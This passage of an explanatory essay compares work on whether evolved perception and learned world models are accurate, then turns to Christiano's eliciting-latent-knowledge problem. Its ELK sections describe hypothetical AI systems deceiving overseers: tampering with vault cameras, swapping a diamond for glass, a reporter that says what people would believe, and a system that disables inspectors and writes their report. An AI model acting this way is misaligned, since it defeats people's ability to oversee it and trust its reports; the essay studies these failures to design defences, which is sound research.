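*Natural selection and veridical perceptions* (Mark, Marion and Hoffman, 2010) begins with a game in which agents meet in pairs and each takes one of three territories, which hold between 1 and 100 units of food. A "truth" agent sees exactly how much food is in each territory. A "simple" agent sees a territory as green if the food exceeds some threshold and as red otherwise, and it picks at random among the green ones. When the two types meet, the simple agent chooses first because it takes less time to gather its information. The truth agent also uses more energy to gather its extra information.

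Mark and colleagues solve a version of this game exactly. With a threshold of 58, about the best for a simple agent that chooses first, their formulas lead to these average payoffs before any energy cost:

| | Against a truth agent | Against a simple agent |
|---|---|---|
| A truth agent earns | 63.0 | 55.1 |
| A simple agent earns | 69.7 | 59.1 |

Simple agents earn more against either opponent, so they take over the population. Their advantage comes from choosing first, since a truth agent with first choice would earn 75.5. The game shows that gathering detailed information can lose an agent more than it gains. It doesn't show that false perceptions can win, because every territory that looks green has more than 58 units of food.

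The stronger result depends on payoffs that don't simply rise with quantity. *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. Suppose the frog sees only two colours. If moderately salty pools look green, and fresh and very salty pools both look red, it can easily find the pools it needs. If saltier pools look green and fresher ones red, each colour includes both good and bad pools. In simulations by Mark and colleagues, agents that could group quantities by payoff were typically fitter than agents whose perceptions had to preserve the order of the quantities.

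Researchers in this debate call perception *veridical* if it preserves such structure, which is a different standard from the realist criterion. The frog that sees moderately salty pools as green fails to distinguish fresh pools from very salty ones, but that omission doesn't make it wrong about any pool. A supporter of Hoffman could answer that human perception represents much more than two colours. We see things as larger or smaller, nearer or farther, and if that ordering reflected only payoffs, we would be wrong about the world. The simulations can't settle this, because their agents' perceptions don't represent order.

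### One best guess or every possibility

*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, 2017) supports the interface theory with a theorem that compares two ways for an organism to use the same sensory evidence. The "truth" organism works out the most probable state of each territory, then goes to the territory where that state has the highest payoff. The "fitness-only" organism computes each territory's expected payoff, weighting the payoff in every possible state by that state's probability.

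Suppose one pool has a 60% chance of being worth 5 and a 40% chance of being worth nothing, while another is certainly worth 4. The truth organism treats the first pool as worth 5, goes there and gets 3 on average. The fitness-only organism goes to the second pool and gets 4.

The names of the two strategies are misleading. Both organisms start from the same probabilities, and the fitness-only organism needs those probabilities to be right. The truth organism loses because it keeps only its best guess, like a dealer who is told that a stone has a 60% chance of being real and pays as if it were certainly real. The result is therefore consistent with the theorem that the true distribution is at least as good as any other for every decision problem.

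An interface theorist can reply that an animal doesn't have to compute any of this. Evolution could give it a single number for each way a pool can look, and an animal that followed those numbers would choose as well as the fitness-only organism without representing the state of any pool. That is correct as long as the payoffs stay the same. But Prakash and colleagues point out that fitness also depends on the organism, its condition and what it is trying to do, all of which their theorem holds fixed. A hungry frog and a frog about to lay eggs, for example, need different numbers for the same pool.

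Another argument for the interface theory is that payoffs rarely follow the structure of the world. In *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020) prove that when there are many possible states, a payoff function for a single task almost never preserves structures such as an ordering. If we assign eleven different payoffs at random to eleven quantities, the chance that the payoffs steadily rise or fall as the quantity increases is 2/11!, or about one in 20 million. But payoffs in nature aren't random in this way. Two pools with nearly the same amount of salt are about equally good for a frog's eggs.

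### What changing goals do to perception

Hoffman and Singh (2012) considered animals with several payoff functions. They saw no principled reason to expect that having more payoff functions would make perception accurate, but they left the question open until someone modelled it. Berke and colleagues did so a decade later with the same kind of simulation.

They argue that an animal has many goals but only one way of seeing. Their frog also eats fly larvae, and the most nutritious larvae live in fresh water. If fresh and very salty pools both look red, even when the frog is hungry, it can find a place for its eggs but can't tell which pools have the most nutritious larvae.

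In the simulations, each agent sees each of eleven quantities of a resource as either red or green, and these colours stay fixed for its lifetime. The agent knows which payoff function currently applies, so it works out which colour has the higher average payoff and takes something of that colour. A population of 1,000 agents makes 100 such choices per generation, and agents with higher payoffs tend to have more offspring. Each of an offspring's eleven colours has a 0.1% chance of differing from its parent's. Berke and colleagues count perception as veridical if a single boundary separates the red quantities from the green ones, which is true of only about 1% of the possible colourings.

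They ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each number of payoff functions and recorded how often the most common colouring at the end was veridical:

| Number of payoff functions | Simulations ending with veridical perception |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | More than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

The 8% in the first row is mostly accidental, because grouping by payoff also preserves the order when the best quantities happen to lie near one end of the scale.

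Accurate perception can win even when an animal has only two goals, if those goals are different enough. In a second set of simulations, with two payoff functions, it won 10% of the time when the functions were nearly identical, 91% when they overlapped by about half, and every time when they overlapped by about a tenth. Each payoff function has a single peak, so neighbouring quantities have similar payoffs. Grouping neighbours together therefore helps with many goals, whereas grouping the two extremes together helps only with goals for which both extremes are about equally good or bad.

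The evolved perception was accurate but very coarse. With 2,000 payoff functions, 82% of the final agents divided the scale near its middle, so they could tell only whether a quantity was low or high. The result also requires perception to stay the same when goals change, since otherwise each goal could have its own interface. Berke and colleagues cite evidence that human perception is fixed in this way, but they acknowledge that this is controversial and make their argument conditional on it. They also expect that if perception had more dimensions than there were tasks, each dimension could specialize in one task.

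Engineers can similarly train a separate world model for every task. Yang (2026) criticizes this practice in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, arguing that all the tasks share one world with one set of physical laws. A shared model can reuse what it has learned about those laws, but it has to serve every task at once, as the frog's eyes do.

Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, works out which distinctions a shared way of perceiving has to preserve. Let f(w) be the value of state w for task f. The distance between two states is the average, over all tasks, of the squared difference in their values:

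σ²(w₁, w₂) = average over f of (f(w₁) − f(w₂))².

Merging two states adds error only if this distance is positive. Suppose fresh and very salty pools are equally common, and both are worth 0 for laying eggs. For finding food, a fresh pool is worth 4 and a very salty one is worth 0. If half of the frog's choices are about eggs and half are about food, the distance is (0 + 16)/2 = 8. If the frog can't tell the pools apart, its best estimate of the food value of each is 2. This gives a squared error of 4 on food and 0 on eggs, or 2 on average.

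With enough percepts, the best perceptual system separates two states whenever the difference between them matters for at least one task, and it does not need to separate any others. Adding a task can increase the number of distinctions needed but never reduce it. Dalla Riva calls this standard *ecological veridicality* and presents the results of Hoffman and of Berke and colleagues as two cases of it.

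The second case fits less closely than this suggests. Berke and colleagues' agents have two colours for eleven quantities, so they can't preserve all the distinctions however many tasks they face. Even a single payoff function can give all eleven quantities different payoffs, and an agent with eleven colours would then have a reason to separate them all. Variety of goals matters in these simulations because it determines which quantities an agent should group together when it has too few colours to separate them all. Dalla Riva's theorem also concerns only which states look different, not what each appearance means. An agent that saw red wherever another saw green would do equally well.

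People may not acquire accurate knowledge even when they need it. *Dynamic Control Under Changing Goals* reports two experiments that varied how useful it would be for people to learn the causal structure of a changing environment. The participants did not build causal representations. A person in an experiment may decide that learning the structure isn't worth the effort, whereas evolution in the simulations had 1,500 generations to find a good way of seeing.

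### Two models of a faulty lift

In reinforcement learning, engineers sometimes train a world model to be useful for particular goals without requiring it to predict everything that a camera would show. Christopher Grimm and colleagues set out a formal version of this idea in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). A *value function* v gives the total future payoff that an agent expects from each state. Two models are *value equivalent*, for a chosen set of policies and value functions, if they always agree about the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state. If the model P̃ already has the rewards right, it is enough that for every action the policies take and every chosen v,

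Σ P̃(s′ | s, a) v(s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

This can hold even if P̃ is wrong about every single event. Suppose a delivery robot uses a faulty lift that stops at floor 0 half the time and at floor 2 half the time. A model represents the lift as always stopping at floor 1. Whether that matters depends on what the floors are worth:

| Value of floors 0, 1 and 2 | Expected value in reality | Expected value in the model |
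|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the robot earns a point for each floor it climbs, the model gives the correct expected value, even though every journey it predicts is wrong. But if the robot has to deliver a parcel to floor 1, the model leads it to choose the lift, which never stops there, over a staircase that gets it there half the time.

A model that gives the right expected value for both goals must be right about the lift. The second goal requires a probability of 0 for floor 1, and the first then requires 1/2 for floor 2, which leaves 1/2 for floor 0. Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of value-equivalent models shrinks as one adds policies and value functions, until only the true environment remains. When there are fewer goals, several models can give the right values. They regard this as an advantage, because a model with limited capacity can use that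 capacity to represent what affects the agent's decisions.

The principle helps explain the success of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games without being given their rules. Its designers trained its internal model to predict rewards, values and good moves, but did not require it to reproduce the board or the screen. The model is similar in this respect to the frog's way of seeing pools according to their use.

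The opposite approach, training a model for accuracy and then using it to plan, also has a problem. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Nathan Lambert and colleagues found that a model's accuracy in predicting the next state did not reliably indicate how well an agent could use it. They altered a model so that it led to much worse control while its predictions scored about as well as before. This is possible because the score averages over all predictions, which gives little weight to the few that a decision depends on.

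*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models that describe websites in words, discusses some that describe only what a click would change. These short descriptions work about as well as full pages for comparing possible next clicks. But they deteriorate fastest as plans get longer, perhaps because a later step is more likely to depend on something an earlier description left out.

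### Familiar parts in new combinations

If a world model has learned how its surroundings work, it should remain accurate when the goal changes. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan et al., 2026) tests whether current models do. In one of its training sets, a robot pushes a block to a target position. The recordings come from experts at this task, so when the robot is far from the block, it nearly always moves towards it. A model could predict this footage well by assuming that the robot approaches the block whatever action it takes.

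In symbols, the model should learn the effect of each action, P(s′ | s, a). But if the expert policy π takes action a with probability π(a | s), the model can fit the footage by learning only

Σₐ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a),

which is how the world usually changes when the expert is in control. A good score on the experts' footage is therefore weak evidence of predictive adequacy, because it leaves other actions almost untested.

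Nam and colleagues therefore gave the robot a new task: avoiding the block. This required only movement across a flat surface, and the robot had encountered each position and each action in training. Only the combinations were unusual, such as being far from the block and moving away from it. The full benchmark has eight such variants, based on four tasks: moving between two rooms, pushing a block, inserting a peg and handling a cube.

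The researchers trained models on the original tasks only. Five models worked from images, and three others received the true positions of the robot and the objects, so poor vision could not explain those three models' failures. For each model, the researchers measured how far its predictions drifted over 5 and 25 steps and how often a planner using it reached the goal.

When the models had the true positions and the task required only free movement, planning worked at least as well as on the original tasks. When the task required contact with an object, planning became less successful in every case, and prediction errors often grew by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Performance generally dropped more under the new goals for the models that worked from images.

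Nam and colleagues attribute the difference to how the parts of a scene interact. A robot in open space moves the same way wherever the block is, so a model can combine what it knows about the robot with what it knows about the block. Once the robot touches the block, the effect of an action depends on their exact arrangement. A model could still handle a new arrangement if each part of the next state depended on only a few variables and the training footage contained all the relevant combinations of those variables. Nam and colleagues leave open how to build models that learn such local rules.

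The experiment also shows that a low average prediction error is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to be useful in planning. In open space, a planner can succeed with a poor forecast because many routes lead to the goal. In a variant of the two-room task, every kind of model predicted the new routes better than the original ones, but planning with the image-based models got worse. The researchers suspect that these models' internal representations distorted the differences between positions that the planner relied on.

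Nam and colleagues tested for the suspected shortcut directly by changing the action while keeping the state the same, then measuring how much the model's prediction changed. The predictions changed least in situations where the experts had behaved most uniformly. This would be expected if the model had learned the experts' habits, although the researchers note that a small change doesn't by itself mean the prediction is wrong. All the tasks were simulated, and errors in different models' internal representations are hard to compare, so the results are better evidence about whether each model works with new goals than about which model is best.

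### Street maps and orbits

Earlier experiments found similar gaps in networks that had learned to continue sequences. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. Nearly every turn the trained networks proposed was legal, which might seem to show that they had learned the street map.

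Vafa and colleagues tested for a map by comparing pairs of journeys. If two journeys have reached the same junction and share a destination, any continuation possible for one is possible for the other. If they have reached different junctions, some continuation is possible for only one of them. A network that tracks its position on a single consistent map should get both kinds of comparison right, but the trained networks often got them wrong. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by a network's directions, it contained streets that don't exist, some running over other streets at impossible angles.

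These errors had little effect on ordinary journeys. But when the researchers forced detours at a rate of about 1%, one network went from reaching its destination nearly 100% of the time to about two thirds of the time. A network trained on random journeys performed much better with detours than one trained on shortest routes, presumably because random journeys include turns that a sensible driver would avoid. Nam and colleagues later found something similar with robots trained on expert behaviour.

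In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other colleagues turned to physics. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted the future positions of planets accurately. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explains such orbits by a force between bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r:

F = G m₁m₂ / r².

The researchers then trained the network a little further to predict the force on a planet, and used an automated search to find a formula that fitted its predictions. The formula did not resemble Newton's, and it changed when they used a different sample of solar systems.

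Their main method, the *inductive bias probe*, measures how a network tends to generalize when it learns something new. They give the network a small new task whose answers depend only on a supposed underlying state, such as the masses, positions and velocities of the planets, and look at how it extends the answers to new cases. If the network organizes its knowledge around that state, it should treat cases with similar states alike. The orbit network did not do so reliably. The method therefore tests whether the network can use Newtonian mechanics on new problems, which is a stricter test than whether someone could extract that knowledge from it.

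It isn't surprising that the network could predict orbits without the law. Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses in the early seventeenth century, decades before Newton explained them. Someone who knows the ellipse and the planet's speed along it can predict its position without mentioning a force. An instrumentalist can say that the network was a good model for its task. A realist can agree that omitting the force was not an error, but when the network was asked about force, the formula recovered from its answers was false.

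### The board inside an Othello network

All the tests so far depend mainly on a model's outputs, and a network may represent more than its outputs show. *Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models* argues that researchers who claim a network lacks a robust world model should either examine its internals or explain why their tests would reveal everything it can do. Its main example is a network that plays Othello, a board game in which players capture their opponent's discs by trapping them between two of their own.

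Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), trained a transformer on lists of moves from millions of randomly generated Othello games. They gave it no board and no rules, but nearly all the moves it predicted were legal. They then trained *probes*, small classifiers that try to read some fact from a network's internal activity, to classify each square as empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified fewer than 2% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified about a quarter of them on an untrained network.

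A successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses what the probe finds. Li and colleagues therefore changed the network's internal activity so that a probe would read a different board, with one disc flipped. The network's predictions changed to match the legal moves on the altered board, even when that board could never arise in a real game. This is good evidence that the representation of the board helps produce the predictions.

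The Othello studies also show how an internal test can miss information that is present in a network. Simpler, *linear* probes, which only add up weighted signals from the network, had been wrong about roughly one square in five when they were trained to identify discs as black or white. Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that linear probes worked well when they were trained to identify whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The network had represented the board in a simple form that the earlier linear probes missed.

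This supports the view that a failed test is weak evidence that a world model is missing. But a successful probe can make a world model look better than it is. In the street-map study, a probe could read the current junction from the networks' internal activity about nine times out of ten, even though the directions the networks gave did not fit any consistent map. When Vafa and colleagues applied their inductive bias probe to Othello networks in 2025, the networks tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. The boards may have been readable from the networks' activity, but the legal moves mattered more when the networks learned something new.

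Probes and behavioural tests answer different questions. A probe shows that information is available to a researcher who already knows what to look for, and researchers have also used probes to look for truth in language models. A behavioural test shows whether the system gets something right in the situations tested. A driver who needs a detour isn't helped by a network that represents a junction correctly if its directions lead to a street that doesn't exist. Someone who hopes to extract more from the network, or worries about what it might do later, has more reason to care about information that doesn't appear in its outputs. Altering the network's internal activity, as Li and colleagues did, is valuable because it connects what a probe reads to what the network does.

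### Errors that another goal would expose

Most of these results depend on the range of goals. The frog's inability to distinguish fresh pools from very salty ones does no harm until the frog gets hungry, and the model of the lift is adequate until someone needs floor 1. The robot that learned to push fails when it has to avoid a block, and the network that gives taxi directions fails when it has to take a detour. Each model was useful for a narrow set of goals and stopped being useful when the goals became broader, so these experiments are no reason to prefer an inaccurate model for an agent that will face many different tasks.

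The orbit experiment is different because its training task never required the network to learn the force. If the researchers had not tested for the force, the network's predictions of ordinary orbits would have given them no sign that anything was missing. Another goal, such as predicting the path of a spacecraft that passes close to a planet, could still expose the gap. Dalla Riva's theorem applies to a difference that no goal depends on. Merging the two states does not reduce performance, so neither evolution nor training by reward favors separating them, however long it continues.

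Experimenters can find even these gaps because they built the simulated worlds and can look up their true states. Li and colleagues knew where every disc was, and Vafa and colleagues could calculate the force on every planet. An owner whose diamond may have been replaced by a perfect glass copy has no such record to check the model against.

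## Constructed cases: asking a predictor what it knows

The owner of the vault can't look up whether her diamond is real, but the predictor may already represent the answer. Christiano and colleagues call the task of getting such a system to report what it represents *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK.

Christiano and colleagues want a method of training a reporter to answer people's questions. The method may use only a little more computation than training the predictor alone, and it must leave the forecasts about as good as before. Above all, the reporter must not give one answer when the system unambiguously "knows" that another is better. The method must also work however the predictor represents the world. No experiment on existing systems could establish that it does, so they test their ideas mainly against invented cases.

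### Two reporters that agree on easy questions

The obvious method is to train the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence. Engineers could let a weak AI system run the vault, so that any tampering with the camera is clumsy and people can follow everything that happens. They would then train the reporter to match people's answers and hope that it stays honest when a stronger system takes over.

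This might work. The predictor already has to figure out what is going on, so the most natural way to answer might be to put its conclusions into human terms. A reporter that does this is a *direct translator*. But a *human simulator* would give the same answers in training. It works out what a person who saw the planned actions and the predicted footage would believe, and reports that. When the stronger system finds a plan that would fool people, the direct translator reports the theft, but the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

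Paul Christiano, the first author of the ELK report, has also written the two reporters as formulas. He describes a person's world model as W = (S, P, Ω, O). S is the set of histories that the person can conceive of, such as one where the diamond stays on its pedestal all night. P gives each history a probability. Ω is the set of possible observations, and O(s) is the observation that a history s would produce. In the vault, we can let an observation ω include both the footage and the list of actions, since people see both. Finally, Answer(q, p) is the person's answer to a question q when p is her probability distribution over histories. If she reasons perfectly from what she sees, she gives

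HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)),

where P(s | O(s) = ω) is her distribution after she has observed ω. The human simulator computes this.

The predictor has a model of its own, W′ = (S′, P′, Ω, O′). Its observations are the same as the person's, but it describes histories differently, perhaps point by point. Let c be the correct translation, which turns each history in S′ into a history in S. The direct translator computes

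IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω))).

It draws conclusions in the predictor's model, translates them into the person's histories and only then answers.

Suppose a person thinks there is one chance in 1,000 of a swap that no camera could reveal, and the footage shows a stone on the pedestal. She remains 99.9% sure that the diamond is there, so HumanAnswer is "yes". But the predictor's model implies that one of the actions opens a trapdoor under the pedestal, and it gives histories with a swap a probability of 99%. The translation c turns those histories into the person's own history of a swap, so IntendedAnswer is "no". She already had the concept of a swap but gave it too low a probability.

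A comment under *ARC's first technical report* (2021), the forum post that announced the ELK report, addresses whether a correct c exists. It argues that it can be unambiguous whether the thing a person would describe as the diamond sitting there really happened, even though any translation between two models will hide a good deal. For instance, if the predictor represents bacteria and the person has no such concept, an illness will look like noise to her. HumanAnswer doesn't need c, which is a reason to fear that training will produce it first.

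### Ten thousand labels

Suppose the owner's staff watch 10,000 recordings and label each one "diamond there" or "diamond gone". In 100 of the recordings, a trick fools them into writing "diamond there" when the diamond is gone. Suppose also that the predictor's model is right every time, and that training deducts one point from a reporter for each answer that differs from the label.

The direct translator loses 100 marks, while the human simulator loses none because it makes the same 100 mistakes as the staff. Training therefore favours the human simulator, even though the direct translator is always right. More recordings of the same kind would widen the gap, to 1,000 marks with 100,000 recordings.

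Better labelling removes the simulator's lead but doesn't put the other reporter ahead. If the staff find and discard the 100 bad recordings, both reporters get perfect marks on the other 9,900. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that training a system on faultless answers doesn't favour telling the truth over telling people what they think is true. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume faultless labels because they think that engineers could plausibly get the error rate low enough, and that the problem is hard even then.

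### A builder and a breaker

Christiano and colleagues describe their research as a game between a *builder*, who proposes a way of training the reporter, and a *breaker*, who describes a possible world in which it fails. That world can be unlikely, but the breaker must argue that the system understands the question and gives a clearly wrong answer despite knowing the right one. A system would fail in this way if it predicted all the effects of a theft but denied that one had occurred.

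In one of the builder's proposals, a human operator writes the labels instead of the onlookers. The operator runs the vault, tries to fool the onlookers, and then records what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator uses number 9, while an onlooker checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates the onlooker gets this case wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

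The breaker replies with a reporter that still reasons in human concepts but does it much better than the onlooker. It checks all 100 weaknesses and finds the tampering. It is wrong only when the predictor has also missed the trick, and the direct translator is wrong in those cases too, so the two still perform equally well. Their answers differ only later, when the system exploits a fact about transistors that no human model of the world includes.

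The builder can then use AI assistants to teach people what they don't know, so that the operator's tricks include ones based on new science. But training may find useful patterns with much less computation than it takes to explain them. Christiano and colleagues compare a program that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why they fold that way, which could take far more computation to train. If explaining everything the predictor has learned takes much more computation than training it did, the method breaks the rule on how much computation it may use.

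People could also skip the explanations and adopt whichever world model predicts best. In the worst case, that model has no variable for diamonds or robbers. Anyone who adopts it can make excellent forecasts but no longer knows how to label a recording "diamond there", so they still need c.

Since labels alone don't separate the two reporters, the builder can also penalize how a reporter works, for example by deducting λ marks for each bit in its description. The human simulator must contain a whole model of how people think, while the direct translator needs only definitions of human concepts in the predictor's terms. If the translator's description is 5,000 bits shorter, it scores higher even on the 10,000 flawed labels, as long as λ is more than 100/5,000, or 0.02. The breaker answers that the translator's description gets longer as the predictor's concepts become more remote from ours,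 while the length of the simulator's depends only on people. To count the people in a room, the translator might have to work up from fields to atoms, molecules, and then solid bodies. If its description is longer than the simulator's, any positive λ adds to the simulator's advantage.

A penalty on computing time works better. The simulator has to infer everything from the footage as a person would, while the translator can look up conclusions the predictor has already reached. But the penalty would still favor the simulator if looking them up is slow. With 10¹³ variables in the predictor, consulting one in every thousand takes 10¹⁰ steps, and simulating a person might take fewer. Some inferences are extremely slow, though, so a well-chosen set of training cases might make simulation slower than translation. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample much less conclusive than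 the earlier ones and leave finding such a training set as an open problem.

Christiano and colleagues also consider comparing answers across cases. Suppose a thief puts a screen in front of the camera on two nights, and the footage is almost identical except that the screen's edge is visible on one of them. A human simulator reports tampering only on the night the edge is visible, which should look suspicious. The breaker replies that a reporter could learn to pass whatever consistency tests people can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some such way of cheating always exists, though they describe their argument as far from watertight.

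In these cases, both the person and the predictor reason with Bayes nets, which real systems only partly resemble. Christiano and colleagues answer that a method that fails in a tidy setting is unlikely to work in a messy one. A more serious limit is that the cases don't show that training would find the human simulator, only that nothing in the proposed methods rules it out. Someone who thinks honesty will usually generalize can accept every counterexample and wait for tests on real language models. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that the worst-case problem has a solution at perhaps 50%.

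### Can a useful reporter replace a correct one?

ELK seems to require a notion of correctness that doesn't depend on anyone's goals, because the direct translator is the reporter that is right about the diamond. An instrumentalist might hope to avoid this by asking for a reporter that is useful to the owner, but its usefulness would be hard to measure.

Suppose the system is considering two plans:

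| Plan | Chance that the diamond stays safe | Chance that the footage shows a diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Catch the thief | 90% | 90% |
| Swap the diamond for glass | 0% | 99% |

With a direct translator, the owner learns that the swap would lose the diamond, so she chooses to catch the thief. She is happy with the next morning's footage 90% of the time. With a human simulator, she learns that the swap looks safer, chooses it, and is happy with the footage 99% of the time. If she rates reporters by how well things seem to turn out, she will prefer the human simulator, and training on her ratings will produce a human simulator.

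The instrumentalist can fairly reply that she measured the wrong thing. She wants to keep the diamond, not to see it on film, and the direct translator serves that goal better. It does so because the diamond is safe 90% of the time under one plan and never under the other. Usefulness in this sense depends on whether the diamond is safe, which is what the realist asks about. The new standard is coherent, but it doesn't make training any easier, because a trainer who has only the camera can't measure either one.

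The owner could wait for long-run outcomes. If she eventually sells the stone, a jeweller will notice if it is glass, and engineers could then correct the label on the old recording. This would help with every fake that someone eventually exposes, but the jeweller is in effect one more sensor, and a capable system might choose a plan that fools him too. Christiano and colleagues worry most about a system that incapacitates the people sent to inspect the vault and writes their report itself. Waiting also doesn't help if the harm is irreversible.

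The ELK report describes a more ambitious way to judge by the long run, which is to let people in the future do the judging. The owner considers the people her system's plans could lead to, usually versions of herself tomorrow, and picks the one she would most trust to decide. That person picks another in the same way, and so on. The system then chooses the action that the last person in the chain would like best. Each person judges only what happens over the next day or so, so nobody today has to say what a good future is.

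This gives usefulness a large role, but every step still needs correct answers. Before the owner hands over to tomorrow's self, she has to know that tomorrow's self is alive and well, and is not an actor or a video. The scheme works only if the reporter is right about such plain facts, so Christiano and colleagues think ELK contains much of the difficulty.

Correct answers to plain questions aren't enough either. Christiano and colleagues describe a marketer who picks the one ten-second advertisement that will make a particular viewer devote his life to paperclips five years later. Questions about his health or safety would reveal nothing wrong. They suggest comparing the viewer's possible future selves, each of whom saw a different advertisement, since nearly all of them would dislike the paperclips, but they say this idea needs much more work.

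### Where usefulness belongs

Usefulness is more plausible as a way to decide what a question means. Suppose people believe that bad air, which they call miasma, causes influenza, while a predictor represents viruses. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and someone asks whether there was miasma. The literal answer is no, because miasma doesn't exist. Christiano and colleagues would intuitively like the reporter to say yes, because something real causes the pattern of illness that people use the word to explain. If someone had poisoned the guests instead, the answer should be no, even if the pattern of illness looked the same.

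The translation here depends partly on what people use the word for. Once that is settled, a poisoner makes the answer wrong whether or not anyone finds out. Christiano and colleagues would not count a miasma case as a decisive failure of any method, because the concept is too vague. They have clearer cases in mind, such as a chair that someone secretly replaces with an identical one. They would accept disagreement over whether it is "the same chair", but not a report that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it. They mainly want a reporter to explain why things look normal.

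Usefulness is also part of what ELK counts as knowledge. One sign it gives that a system knows about something is that a feature of the system's computation is robustly correlated with that thing, and that this correlation is partly why the system's forecasts are good. A predictor easily meets this test if its forecast of a diamond depends on an imminent swap. But if a perfect glass copy is already in the vault, the predictor may represent nothing about the difference. In that case ELK requires nothing of the reporter, although a model that contains a diamond is still wrong by the realist criterion. ELK therefore requires less than realism does, since the reporter only has to be right about the hidden facts that the predictor's success depends on.

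### Catching interference with held-out sensors

In *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* (2022), John Wentworth wants only to detect whether a plan interferes with the sensors. He gives up on a reporter that answers in words, and he thinks interference is the more important question anyway. He proposes hiding some sensors from the planner, the part of the system that chooses actions, while training the predictor on all of them.

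Let X be the earlier readings of the ordinary sensors, Y their later readings and u(Y) the owner's rating of Y. The planner chooses the actions A that maximize

E[u(Y) | do(A), X],

where E is the expected value according to the predictor and do(A) means that the system carries out A. The held-out readings appear nowhere in this formula, so the planner gains nothing by faking them. If covering one camera costs 1 and covering two costs 2, it will cover only the camera that counts. The predictor will then forecast a diamond on the ordinary camera and an empty pedestal on the hidden one. When the owner sees the mismatch, she can cancel the plan before anyone acts on it.

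This may be the best case for the instrumentalist, because it uses only forecasts of observables. Nobody has to find a variable for the diamond or say what the predictor believes. But it works only if at least one sensor would reveal the trick. Readers of Wentworth's post pointed out that a screen placed far enough from the cameras would fool all of them, as would a counterfeit diamond, even though the planner had no reason to fool the hidden ones. The more ordinary cameras there are, the more likely the easiest trick is to fool the hidden ones too. Held-out sensors should therefore be of a different kind, such as a heat probe when the others are cameras.

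Another reader objected that the owner can safely use the alarm only once. If she keeps redesigning the system until the alarm stops, she is selecting for systems that the alarm can't catch. Wentworth agreed that his proposal can reveal a failure but doesn't solve ELK. Someone else replied that a few attempts would still provide some evidence, especially if each took a completely different approach, but that it would weaken with each attempt.

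An outside thief is harder to catch than the planner, because he may want to fool every sensor. If he doesn't know about a tiny flaw in the diamond, his fake won't have it, and the flaw will disappear from the predictor's forecasts of later images. If he can run the reporter himself, he can wait for its answer and do the opposite, which may make the problem impossible in principle.

Between these extremes is a thief who has the diamond and can copy it perfectly, but has no access to the system. The forecast for each sensor may then be the same whether or not the theft succeeds, so the predictor need not calculate whether it does. Wentworth still expects a solution to exist, because the actions carry information about the theft. One would have to use the predictor's world model to work out consequences that the predictor never calculated. Forecasts of observables no longer help with this,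 and one again needs to know what the model's latent variables stand for.

### Beliefs that track the truth

In *ELK Thought Dump*, Demski tries to define a good reporter using the philosopher Robert Nozick's definition of knowledge. Under Nozick's definition, someone knows that the diamond is there if it is there, she believes it is there, and her belief *tracks* the truth, meaning that she would not believe it if the diamond weren't there and would believe it if it were.

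Demski has to decide what "would" means. Nozick seems to have intended counterfactuals, where we imagine changing one fact and ask what follows. Suppose someone tips the first domino in a long row and the predictor forecasts that the last will fall. If we imagine a hand reaching in to hold up only the last domino, the predictor would still expect it to fall. By the counterfactual test, then, the predictor didn't know that the last domino would fall, which seems wrong. Demski therefore uses conditional probabilities, and asks how often the reporter says "yes" when the answer is yes and how often it says "yes" when the answer is no. This reduces the last two conditions to a strong correlation between the reporter's answers and the facts.

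A correlation can hold in training and fail later, as Demski himself warns. Suppose that the diamond is missing in 1,000 of the 10,000 recordings, including 100 where a trick fools the staff. The human simulator says "there" whenever the diamond is present and in 10% of the cases where it is missing. Once the planner starts searching for plans that get a "there" from the reporter, it will choose a plan that loses the diamond only if the plan fools people, so that 10% could rise to almost 100%.

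He also suggests that a belief means an event to the extent that it tracks that event. On the 10,000 recordings, the human simulator's "there" matches the staff's beliefs every time and the diamond's presence 99% of the time. By this standard, it mostly means "the staff believe that the diamond is there". That seems right, but only the 100 recordings where the staff were wrong show it, and a trainer who relies on the staff can't tell which those are.

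Demski's first truth-tracking proposal is to describe the predictor from outside. An observer has a probability distribution that covers the world, events people can understand, and every step of the predictor's computation. To find out whether the diamond is there, the observer calculates the probability that it is, given the *trace*, the record of what the predictor computed. Suppose the diamond is there on 90% of nights, and one unit in the predictor is active on 95% of those nights but on only 5% of the others. If the unit is silent tonight, the probability that the diamond is there is

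(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32.

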